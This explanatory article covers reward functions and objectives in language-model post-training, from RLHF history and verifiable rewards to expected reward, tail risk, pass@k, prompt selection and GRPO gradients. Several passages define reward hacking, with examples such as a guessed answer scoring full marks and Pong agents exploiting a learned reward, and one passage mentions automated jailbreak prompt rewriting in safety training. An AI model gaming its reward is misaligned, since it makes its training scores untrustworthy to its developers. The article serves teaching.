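# Reward functions for post-training language models: scoring answers and maximising the average score

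## How a language model is trained after pretraining

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in two broad phases. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text, mostly web pages. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to make the model useful. This includes training it to answer questions, follow instructions, solve harder problems and decline some requests. In much of post-training, the model writes answers to prompts, a reward function gives each answer a numerical score, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

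A base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, continues text, which is a different skill from answering. In an example from Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook on training with human feedback, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and a remark about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's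 instructions helpfully and safely, and making the model bigger does not remove that difference.

### Prompts, answers and their probabilities

The prompt, written x, is all the text that the model receives, including any instructions and earlier conversation. The answer, written y, is everything the model produces for that prompt, and is also called the response, completion or output. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by scoring what it does, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy if the prompt is treated as the situation and the whole answer as the action. The policy is usually written π, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x.

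The network only ever produces probabilities for one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer has to come from multiplication, as Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out. Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and an answer of three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and the special token that ends the answer. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 as the opening token, gives the full stop 0.8 once "Paris" is there, and gives the end token 0.9 after that. Then

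π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

In a hundred answers sampled from this model, about 36 would be exactly this one. The rest might be longer sentences that also name Paris, or something else. A base model could well respond to a question about France with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. For such a model, the opening probability might be 0.02 instead of 0.5, and the probability of the whole answer would be 0.0144. Post-training changes a model's behaviour by changing probabilities like these.

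The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer. An answer of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 10⁻²³. There are far too many possible answers of that length to list and score, so training with rewards has to use a sample of answers that the model writes.

### Imitating answers and scoring them

The next step after pretraining is usually supervised fine-tuning, which needs prompts paired with good answers rather than text alone. People or another model may write the answers. The developers adjust the parameters to make each given answer more probable, which means minimising −log π(y | x). For the Paris answer, that quantity falls from about 1.02 to 0.11 (with natural logarithms) as the answer's probability rises from 0.36 to 0.9. According to the RLHF Book, this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers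 leave out the prompt's tokens so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict what users will type. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT. The Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used around a million examples, mostly written by other language models.

Fine-tuning of this kind teaches the model to imitate examples, so the result depends heavily on their quality. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler problem called distribution shift. In training, the model always continues from text that an expert wrote, but in use it continues from its own earlier tokens. A small mistake can therefore produce text unlike any of the examples, and the model is then likely to make another mistake.

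Training with rewards requires prompts and a way to score the model's answers, but nobody has to write example answers. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used in their last stage carried no human labels, since a separate network produced the scores. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a loop: sample answers from the model, score each one, adjust the parameters to favour higher-scoring answers, and repeat. Because the model generates the answers itself, it gets feedback on the mistakes it actually makes. Imitation only raises the probability of the examples, whereas a training algorithm can also use low scores to make some kinds of answer less likely.

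An answer can earn a score only if the model produces it during training. Clay and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewarding models for producing one exact film quotation, with no credit for a near miss. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, learned to do it reliably after some 40 training steps without progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned to. When the researchers first fine-tuned models on the quotation, reward training succeeded quickly. However, they also found that a reward with partial credit for coming close could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. Many rewards in use are all-or-nothing, which is a good part of why developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on scores.

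### What a reward function is

A reward function R takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, R(x, y). For example, the prompt might be "A train covers 60 km in 45 minutes. What is its average speed in km/h?" The reward function could be a short program that compares the last number in the answer with the stored solution, 80, and returns 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the models of that name, used this rule for school mathematics problems.

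| Answer | R(x, y) |
|---|---|
| "45 minutes is 0.75 hours, and 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80." | 10 |
| "60 ÷ 45 is about 1.33, so the speed is 1.33." | 0 |
| "Trains usually average about 80 km/h, so 80." | 10 |

The prompt has to be an input because "80" would be wrong for a different question. The program scores the whole answer. It does not mark the step where the division by 45 went wrong or supply a better solution. The definition does not restrict how R computes the score, so R can be a program like this one, a neural network fitted to human judgements, or a second language model with a list of written criteria. In each case, training aims to raise the average score over many prompts and sampled answers.

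Supervised fine-tuning also tries to improve a number, its loss, but that loss measures how probable the model finds one particular reference text, whereas R can score any answer, including one that nobody anticipated. The difference matters most where good answers vary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that likelihood training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong word from a set of synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate every reference text, including bad ones. A reward function can in principle penalise the invented fact and ignore the synonym, but whether it does depends on who built it and how.

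A benchmark score measures a model, typically as the share of test questions it gets right, without changing its parameters. The same checking program can compute both rewards and benchmark scores. *Tulu 3* used the training problems of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, for reward training and kept the separate test problems for measurement. The test score of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, probably because there was little left to gain. *Tulu 3* also found that higher rewards on the training problems did not guarantee a higher average across all its benchmarks.

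The training program computes the score outside the network and uses it to make answers more or less probable, so R is not itself a goal that the model holds. The network need not receive the score as an input, and developers can serve the finished model without running a reward function. Training might still leave the model with some internal representation of what graders favour, but whether it does has to be tested on the trained network and can't be inferred from the definition of R.

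The answer that guesses 80 from the usual speed of trains scores the same 10 as the correct calculation, though presumably nobody who set this problem wanted a guess. The intended reward is the score an answer would get if someone judged it exactly as the designers want; papers also call it the ground-truth or gold reward. The proxy reward is the score that the training program actually computes as a stand-in for the intended one. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward through behaviour that the designers did not intend. Clay and colleagues added a length penalty in their quotation experiment to guard against a simple form of reward hacking. Their program looked for the string anywhere in the answer, so a model could improve its chances by rambling.

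### From simulated robots to program-checked answers

The idea of learning a reward from people's judgements came to language models from games and robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it, and perhaps can't demonstrate it. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips from simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the choices and trained the agent on it while collecting more comparisons. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots nearly matched agents that had access to the true scores. The Atari results were less consistent, and on Qbert the agent trained on human feedback never beat the first level.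 A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

The paper also reports an early case of a proxy differing from what its designers wanted. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start rather than throughout training, the fitted function captured only part of the true reward. Agents playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

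By 2020 OpenAI had applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred each model's summaries to the ones the original posters had written. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated the human summaries. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of their advantage. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about 5%, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries about 65% of the time.

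InstructGPT extended this from one task to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's system. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps: supervised fine-tuning on the 13,000 prompts with written answers, fitting a reward model to people's rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and reward training on the further 31,000. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. Scores fell on several public language benchmarks, but the team reversed much of the drop by mixing some pretraining updates back in. They noted that they had matched the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, it said it had used the same training methods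 with small differences in data collection.

Developers next replaced the human judge with a program wherever a program could score the answers. *Tulu 3* gave this method its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in November 2024, and applied it to roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and in following exact instructions. Earlier researchers had already done much the same for mathematics alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its reasoning model R1. According to the RLHF Book, R1's reward training took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. Developers have since devoted a growing share of their computing to this stage.

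Program-checked rewards are used alongside the older methods. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data went into post-training, describes the typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, along with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

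## The objective: the highest average reward over a set of prompts

A reward function scores one answer at a time, whereas the objective of training is a single number for the whole model. Han and Hu state the goal as finding the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[R(x, y)], with x ∼ D and y ∼ π(· | x).

J(π) is the policy's expected reward, which is the average score of the model's answers over every possible prompt and answer, with each pair weighted by its probability. E denotes this expectation, and ∼ means "drawn from". D is the prompt distribution, meaning the training prompts and how often the training program draws each one. π(· | x) is the model's probability distribution over all possible answers to x, where the dot stands for the answer.

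With a short list of prompts and answers, the expectation is the sum of D(x) × π(y | x) × R(x, y) over every prompt-answer pair. Suppose D contains two prompts and the model only gives three answers to each.

| Prompt and its weight in D | Answer | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a train (0.75) | Right speed and unit | 1 | 0.6 |
| | Right speed, wrong unit | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| | Wrong speed | 0 | 0.2 |
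| Summary of a letter (0.25) | Accurate and short | 1 | 0.1 |
| | Accurate but too long | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| | Contains an invented fact | 0 | 0.5 |

The average reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7 on the train question and 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3 on the letter. Weighting the two prompts gives J(π) = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6.

For a real model, developers have to estimate this sum from samples. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) estimated the expected reward for each prompt by averaging the scores of 32 sampled answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward on a prompt is the probability that the model answers correctly, known as the pass rate, and J is the average pass rate.

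### Which changes to the reward matter

An unrestricted policy can set its probabilities for each prompt independently. The best such policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer to each prompt, which raises J in the example from 0.6 to 1. If several answers tie for the top score, any division of probability among them gives the same J, so a model that varies its answers scores no higher than one that always repeats the same top-scoring answer.

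Adding 5 to every score on the letter prompt raises J by 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds for any constant that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Doubling all the rewards also preserves the ranking. Changing the weights from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.01 and 0.99 can change which of two suboptimal policies scores higher, but the best policy still gives the top answer to both prompts. If policies are unrestricted, the weights in D don't affect which policy is best, as long as none of them is zero.

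*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues changes of this kind for decision problems with many steps. One long-known example is potential shaping, which assigns a value to each situation and adds the change in value to the reward at each step. A developer could use it to give a language model partial credit while it is still writing. If finished answers have the value zero, the changes over a complete answer add up to minus the value of the starting point, which is the prompt. The total therefore differs from the original reward only by a constant for each prompt.

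This freedom affects how to read rewards learned from human comparisons. Choices between two answers to the same prompt determine only the difference between their scores, as Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out. An average of 0.6 from such a reward model has no meaning by itself, but the difference between two policies' averages on the same prompts does. In practice, the constants may not be entirely arbitrary. With one reward model, a linear formula applied to a numerical representation of the prompt accounted for 46% to 59% of the variation in expected reward, depending on which of five language models was answering.

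Han and Hu describe a case where even adding a constant to the reward can change the direction of training. Training systems often sample answers from a slightly outdated copy of the model and reweight the samples to correct for the mismatch. The constant can have this effect once developers cap those weights for stability.

A real language model is also heavily restricted, because one set of parameters produces the probabilities for every prompt. In an extreme case, training can adjust only q, the probability of giving a brief answer to any prompt. Brief answers score 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and long answers do the reverse. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, J = 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q), so the best model always gives brief answers. If the weights are swapped, the best model always gives long ones. Multiplying the second prompt's rewards by 4 has the same effect, since J becomes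 0.75q + (1 − q). The weights and relative scale of the rewards therefore determine which prompt gets its higher-scoring answer, but adding a constant to a prompt's rewards still doesn't change which model is best.

In real models, prompts conflict to varying degrees. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) defines this conflict using gradients. A prompt's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises success on that prompt fastest. If the gradients of two prompts have a negative inner product, meaning they point in broadly opposite directions, a small step that helps one tends to hurt the other. *POPE* (2026) describes a similar conflict between problems a model can already solve and new ones.

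Tasks with equal weight in D can still influence training unequally. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, drew tasks with equal probability and measured the size of each task's gradients. Squared gradients for programming problems were up to 15 times as large as those for a set of mathematics problems. In a separate run, squared gradients for basic arithmetic were up to 33 times as large as those for harder mathematics, even though the model had little left to learn from basic arithmetic after the early stages. Training more on the tasks with large gradients lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons.

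Sometimes the weights on different types of prompt hardly matter. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two types of arithmetic puzzle. They had first taught it two methods, one suited to each type, and it initially chose between them at random. Reward training led to near-perfect accuracy whether the mixture of puzzles was 50–50, 75–25 or 90–10. The model could recognise the type of puzzle and already knew a good method for each, so it could behave much like the unrestricted policy. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60% accuracy on an even mixture.

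### What counts as the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a result. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the full text z that the model generates from the result f(z) that a program extracts from it, such as a number in a box. The reward depends only on f(z), but training changes the probability of the entire text, including the reasoning. It is therefore safest to count everything the model writes as the answer y, and to treat the choice of which part to score as part of R.

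Tool use complicates this because the transcript may also contain text the model did not write, such as search results, error messages or program output. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to leave this text out of the training calculation so that only the model's own tokens become more or less probable. The environment's text then serves as context for the model's next tokens.

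Often the score depends on the state of the environment rather than on the transcript, because a model can report that it has fixed a bug when the program still crashes. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the reward is a function of the instruction and the state of the environment, and arrives after a fixed number of turns. For command-line tasks, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes checks on the final state of the container, the isolated software environment in which the model works. In the software repair tasks in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, the model edits a copy of a code repository, and the reward is 1 if the repository's tests pass and 0 otherwise.

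These rewards still fit the form R(x, y) if x includes the initial state of the computer. As long as the machine responds predictably, that state and the model's commands together determine the final state, and so the score. Live websites and simulated users break this assumption, because the same commands can lead to different results. The average then has to cover the environment's behaviour too:

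J(π) = E[R(x, τ)],

where τ, the trajectory, is the complete record of the model's actions and the states and responses that followed. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, treats training on single answers as the special case in which the episode ends after one response.

In a conversation, developers can score each reply separately, treating everything before it as the prompt, or give the whole conversation one score at the end. If they score each reply, a clarifying question in the first turn is scored only on its own, even if it leads to a much better result three turns later. A single score at the end can credit the question for the outcome, but it can also credit a useless remark in the same conversation, and it takes many samples to tell the two apart.

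### What an average hides

A prompt set might put 90% of the weight on ordinary requests and 10% on dangerous ones, such as requests for help making a poison. Model A gets an average reward of 0.80 on both kinds. Model B averages 0.88 on the ordinary requests and 0.08 on the dangerous ones.

| | Ordinary (weight 0.9) | Dangerous (weight 0.1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80 |
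| Model B | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.792 + 0.008 = 0.80 |

The objective ranks the two models equally, and it would rank B higher if B improved to 0.89 on ordinary requests. A rarer failure barely changes the average. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and a model goes from the best score to the worst on one prompt in 100,000, its average falls by 2 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00002.

An average can give a disaster substantial weight if its score is low enough. If the disaster scored −1,000, the same failure would lower J by about 0.01, as much as losing a full point on one prompt in a hundred. With the original scores, the drop is much smaller because the worst possible answer scores only slightly below a useless one.

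Changing the scale does not help with failures that never appear in training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a deployed model may receive billions of requests, so even a one-in-a-million failure will happen often. As with rare good answers, training can act directly only on the failures it samples. The main stage of reward training for *Nemotron 3 Super* used 256 prompts per step with 16 answers each, or 4,096 answers per step. At that rate, a one-in-a-million failure would appear about once in 244 steps, and a huge penalty applied so rarely is a very noisy training signal.

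Zhao and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small model that completed the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard training reduced this probability quickly at first, then reduced it little further. They then trained a second model to find low-scoring completions, and used these to make the probability much lower with the same total number of samples. Average reward was almost the same for both methods.

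### Worst cases, tails and best attempts

The most cautious alternative is to maximise the worst case. This doesn't work for individual answers, because a language model normally gives every string of tokens some probability, including the worst one. Using each model's score on its worst prompt does separate the two models above, if each scores the same on all prompts of one kind. A gets 0.80 and B gets 0.08. However, a single unsolvable prompt would then give every model a score of zero, which training could not improve.

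A compromise is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose nine out of ten answers to a prompt score 1 and the tenth scores −1, so the ordinary mean is 0.8. With α = 0.5, CVaR is the mean of the worst five, (4 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.6, and with α = 0.1 it is −1. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied this measure to language models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that no single α suits both medical advice and creative writing, and train one model that takes α as an extra input.

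Liu and colleagues' version takes only the worst answers to each prompt, then averages over all prompts. This lowers the score of a model that occasionally gives a terrible answer, but not of model B if B reliably scores 0.08 on every dangerous prompt. In that case B's worst answers to each prompt are no worse than its average ones, so A and B still tie at 0.80. A developer who worries about whole categories of prompt has to score the model on its worst prompts as well as its worst answers.

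Best-of-k objectives go the other way and ignore bad attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.1 and k = 8, this is about 0.57. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues for training on this quantity on the grounds that users typically try several times and look for a good answer. For rewards other than 0 and 1, the equivalent is the expected maximum of k scores. A simple way to train on it credits all k answers with the best score, so poor answers become more probable when they appear alongside a good one. *RSPO* (2025) calls this the "hitchhiking" problem.

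Barakat and colleagues explain that training on pass@k can lower a model's success rate on single attempts. The pass@k objective multiplies each prompt's ordinary gradient by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the model's chance of solving the prompt in one attempt. For k = 8, the multiplier is about 3.8 when p is 10% and less than a millionth when p is 90%. The two objectives' gradients point in the same direction on any one prompt, but when prompts share parameters, the extra weight on hard problems can harm performance on easy ones enough to lower the average single-attempt success rate.

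In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) found that standard training to maximise the mean reward raised pass@k for small k but could leave it below the starting model's for large k, because the model's answers had become less varied. They recovered the loss by giving unusual answers a bonus reward.

Tajwar and colleagues suggest maximising the average logarithm of the pass rate instead. This multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/p, where p is its pass rate, and is equivalent to mixing pass@k objectives for all k. A fuller version of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that an approximation to this objective beat direct training on pass@16 even when judged by pass@16, so the best training objective is evidently not always the measure used to judge the model.

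The pass@k formula can also be used to calculate the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in k attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 1% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Ignoring bad attempts therefore makes very little sense when every answer reaches someone, though it is reasonable when a reliable checker picks out the good one.

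The plain mean remains standard for decent reasons. It is simple to estimate and uses every sampled answer, whereas CVaR with α = 0.05 uses only one in twenty. Zhao and colleagues report that methods that concentrate on the tail usually lower average performance. Many applications allow only one attempt, or have no program that could pick the best of several. Developers can also keep the mean and express their priorities by making R harsher or changing D. For example, if dangerous requests made up half the weight instead of a tenth, model A would still score 0.80, but model B would drop to 0.48.

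### How developers choose the prompts

In practice, D is a collection of prompts that developers assemble task by task. It could in principle be the distribution of requests that the finished model will receive, but nobody knows that distribution in advance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and a set of logic problems. It also lists 66,000 prompts for general helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness, so the harmlessness prompts make up at most 8% of the total.

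Other recipes divide the prompts differently. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two mixtures that are 22% programming, 23% or 28% mathematics and about a fifth instruction following. None of its six categories is safety. A model trained on such a mixture may still get safety training, since developers can also teach refusals by imitation beforehand. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), for instance, reports about 135,000 safety examples in its supervised stage.

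Training on many types of task has benefits and drawbacks. *Nemotron 3 Super* used 37 datasets in 21 environments, which are types of task with their own scoring. Two of them concerned safety: one against refusing harmless requests, and one against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions. Training on all 21 together gave steady gains, whereas training on one at a time caused severe losses on other benchmarks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which describes the larger successor, reports that as environments are added, each contributes only a few samples to any one update and the balance becomes harder to maintain. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialised models and used them as teachers for the main one.

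Developers may also change D during training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes repeatedly looking for the model's weakest behaviours, writing new prompts to address them and reweighting the mixture between stages, using about 100,000 prompts in all. Each stage then maximises a different objective J, so average rewards are not comparable between stages.

Within each task, developers select prompts by difficulty. Most training methods compare a model's answers to the same prompt, so a prompt contributes almost nothing to training if all its answers get the same score. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The variance is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.09 at 90%, which is presumably why *Limite 1B* (2026) favours problems with a pass rate near 50%. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) removes only the prompts that the model always solves,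 and adjusts the difficulty as training proceeds. *Rufus-Air* (2026) drops prompts with a pass rate above 80% and those the model never solves. *Laguna* also discards the two extremes, and draws the remaining prompts in proportion to 1 minus the pass rate, so a problem solved 20% of the time comes up four times as often as one solved 80% of the time.

Harder prompts can be necessary for progress as well as efficient. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' puzzle experiments, reward training improved a solution method only when the problems were harder than those in the supervised stage. But the measured pass rates are rough estimates. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) bases them on five attempts at each mathematics problem and two at each programming problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five attempts, which would make the problem look unsolvable.

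The same kind of filter could do harm if developers applied it to safety prompts without adjustment. A model that handles a dangerous request correctly 99% of the time has an 85% chance of passing 16 out of 16 trials, so the filter will probably remove the prompt from D as already solved. A 1% failure rate is excellent on a mathematics problem but may be far too high on a dangerous request. The jailbreak environment in *Nemotron 3 Super* helps prevent this. NVIDIA ran an automated attack that repeatedly rewrote prompts against an early version of the model, and kept the rewrites that often succeeded. D then contains dangerous prompts on which the model still fails often enough to learn from.

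## How scores change the model

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to raise the expected reward J. Each step estimates the gradient ∇J and moves the parameters a small distance along it. The reward function may be a program or another network. Training never needs its derivative, because changing θ changes the probability of each answer but not its score.

### The policy gradient

For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) R(x, y) over all possible answers, so its gradient is the sum of R(x, y) ∇π(y | x). In this form the sum is not an average over the model's own answers, so sampling from the model can't estimate it directly. An identity from calculus solves the problem. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π ÷ π, which means that ∇π = π ∇ log π. Substituting this gives

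∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)].

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, the training program samples some answers, finds for each one the direction that would make it more probable, ∇ log π(y | x), multiplies that direction by the answer's score, and takes the average. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest algorithm of this kind. As Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, the update closely resembles supervised fine-tuning, which also moves along ∇ log π(y | x). If correct answers score 1 and all others score 0, REINFORCE amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers.

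The estimate is noisy, and a baseline makes it less so. A baseline b is a number that the program subtracts from every score before using it. The average gradient doesn't change, because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

E[b ∇ log π(y | x)] = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇(Σ π(y | x)) = b ∇1 = 0.

The proof requires only that b does not depend on the answer whose score it adjusts, so b may depend on the prompt. The usual choice is the average reward for that prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus this average.

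For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and answers correctly with probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ), which is currently 0.25. Then ∇ log π is 1 − p = 0.75 for a correct answer and −p = −0.25 for a wrong one.

| Scores for correct and wrong answers | Gradient from a correct answer | Gradient from a wrong answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.32 |
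| 11 and 10 | 8.25 | −2.5 | 0.1875 | 4.65 |
| 0.75 and −0.25 (average subtracted) | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.22 |

All three versions move the parameter by the same amount on average, but the second would need about 200 times as many samples as the first to be equally precise. When the average score is subtracted, wrong answers also help, because making them less likely makes the correct answer more likely.

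In practice, the average has to come from the sampled answers. One option is to compare each answer's score with the mean score of the others in its group, which keeps the baseline independent of that answer. Many programs instead use the mean of the whole group, which includes the answer's own score, so the baseline is no longer independent. Han and Hu show that this is harmless when the answers come from the current model, because with G answers it only multiplies the estimate by (G − 1) ÷ G, and a slightly larger step size makes up for that.

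### One score for many tokens

The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient splits in the same way:

∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens t.

Multiplying by the advantage therefore gives every token in an answer the same weight. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) states this for GRPO, the algorithm described below. If a model divides by the wrong number, notices, starts again and gets the train's speed right, training makes the mistaken division more likely along with the correction. If it makes one mistake at the end of an otherwise sound 500-token solution, training makes all the sound steps less likely too.

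Much of this misplaced credit cancels over many samples. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt begin with the same 20 tokens. The gradients for those tokens are identical in every answer, and the advantages add up to zero when the baseline is the group mean, so those tokens contribute nothing to the update. Where the answers diverge, a choice gains probability if the answers containing it tend to score above average. With long answers and small groups, however, training may need many samples to distinguish a useful step from one that happened to appear in the same answers.

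Developers can also assign credit to individual parts of an answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, normally trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer, so that each token can have its own advantage. That network takes a lot of compute and is hard to train well. Developers can also use a reward function that scores intermediate steps, if they can write one that does so accurately.

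### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 and later used for the R1 model, does without the second network. For each prompt it samples a group of answers and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two correct with a reward of 1 and six wrong with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. These eight values add up to zero apart from rounding, since 2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58.

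If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Such groups give no signal, so some developers drop prompts that the model always or never solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and therefore give no signal.

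*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the advantages as a function of the success rate p: √((1 − p) ÷ p) for a correct answer and −√(p ÷ (1 − p)) for a wrong one. When only one of eight answers is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. When only one is wrong, it gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces rare successes and strongly discourages rare failures.

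Dividing by the standard deviation can defeat an attempt to express priorities through large penalties. If seven answers score 1 and the eighth scores −1,000, the seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65, the same as if the eighth had scored 0. GRPO removes the overall scale of the rewards for each prompt, although a severe penalty still matters when the group contains intermediate scores. Some variants subtract the mean but skip the division, for this or other reasons.

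GRPO also limits each update with clipping, a rule from PPO. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction, such as 20%, above its value in the model that wrote the answers, a positive advantage stops pushing it up. A matching limit applies when a negative advantage pushes the probability down.

### What different algorithms maximise

With right-or-wrong rewards, a policy's performance on a given prompt depends only on its chance of success, p. Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms follow, on average, the gradient of the mean of h(p) over the prompts, where h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. The gradient of h(p) is h′(p) ∇p, where h′ is the derivative of h, so choosing an algorithm amounts to choosing how heavily to weight each prompt.

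Plain REINFORCE has h(p) = p, so every prompt has a weight of 1. Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes on the correct ones, giving the same total weight to each prompt with at least one correct answer. Its h is roughly log p, with weight 1/p. This is close to the logarithmic objective that Tajwar and colleagues proposed. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. Its weight is therefore roughly 1/√(p(1 − p)), and it roughly maximises 2 arcsin √p, the function with that derivative.

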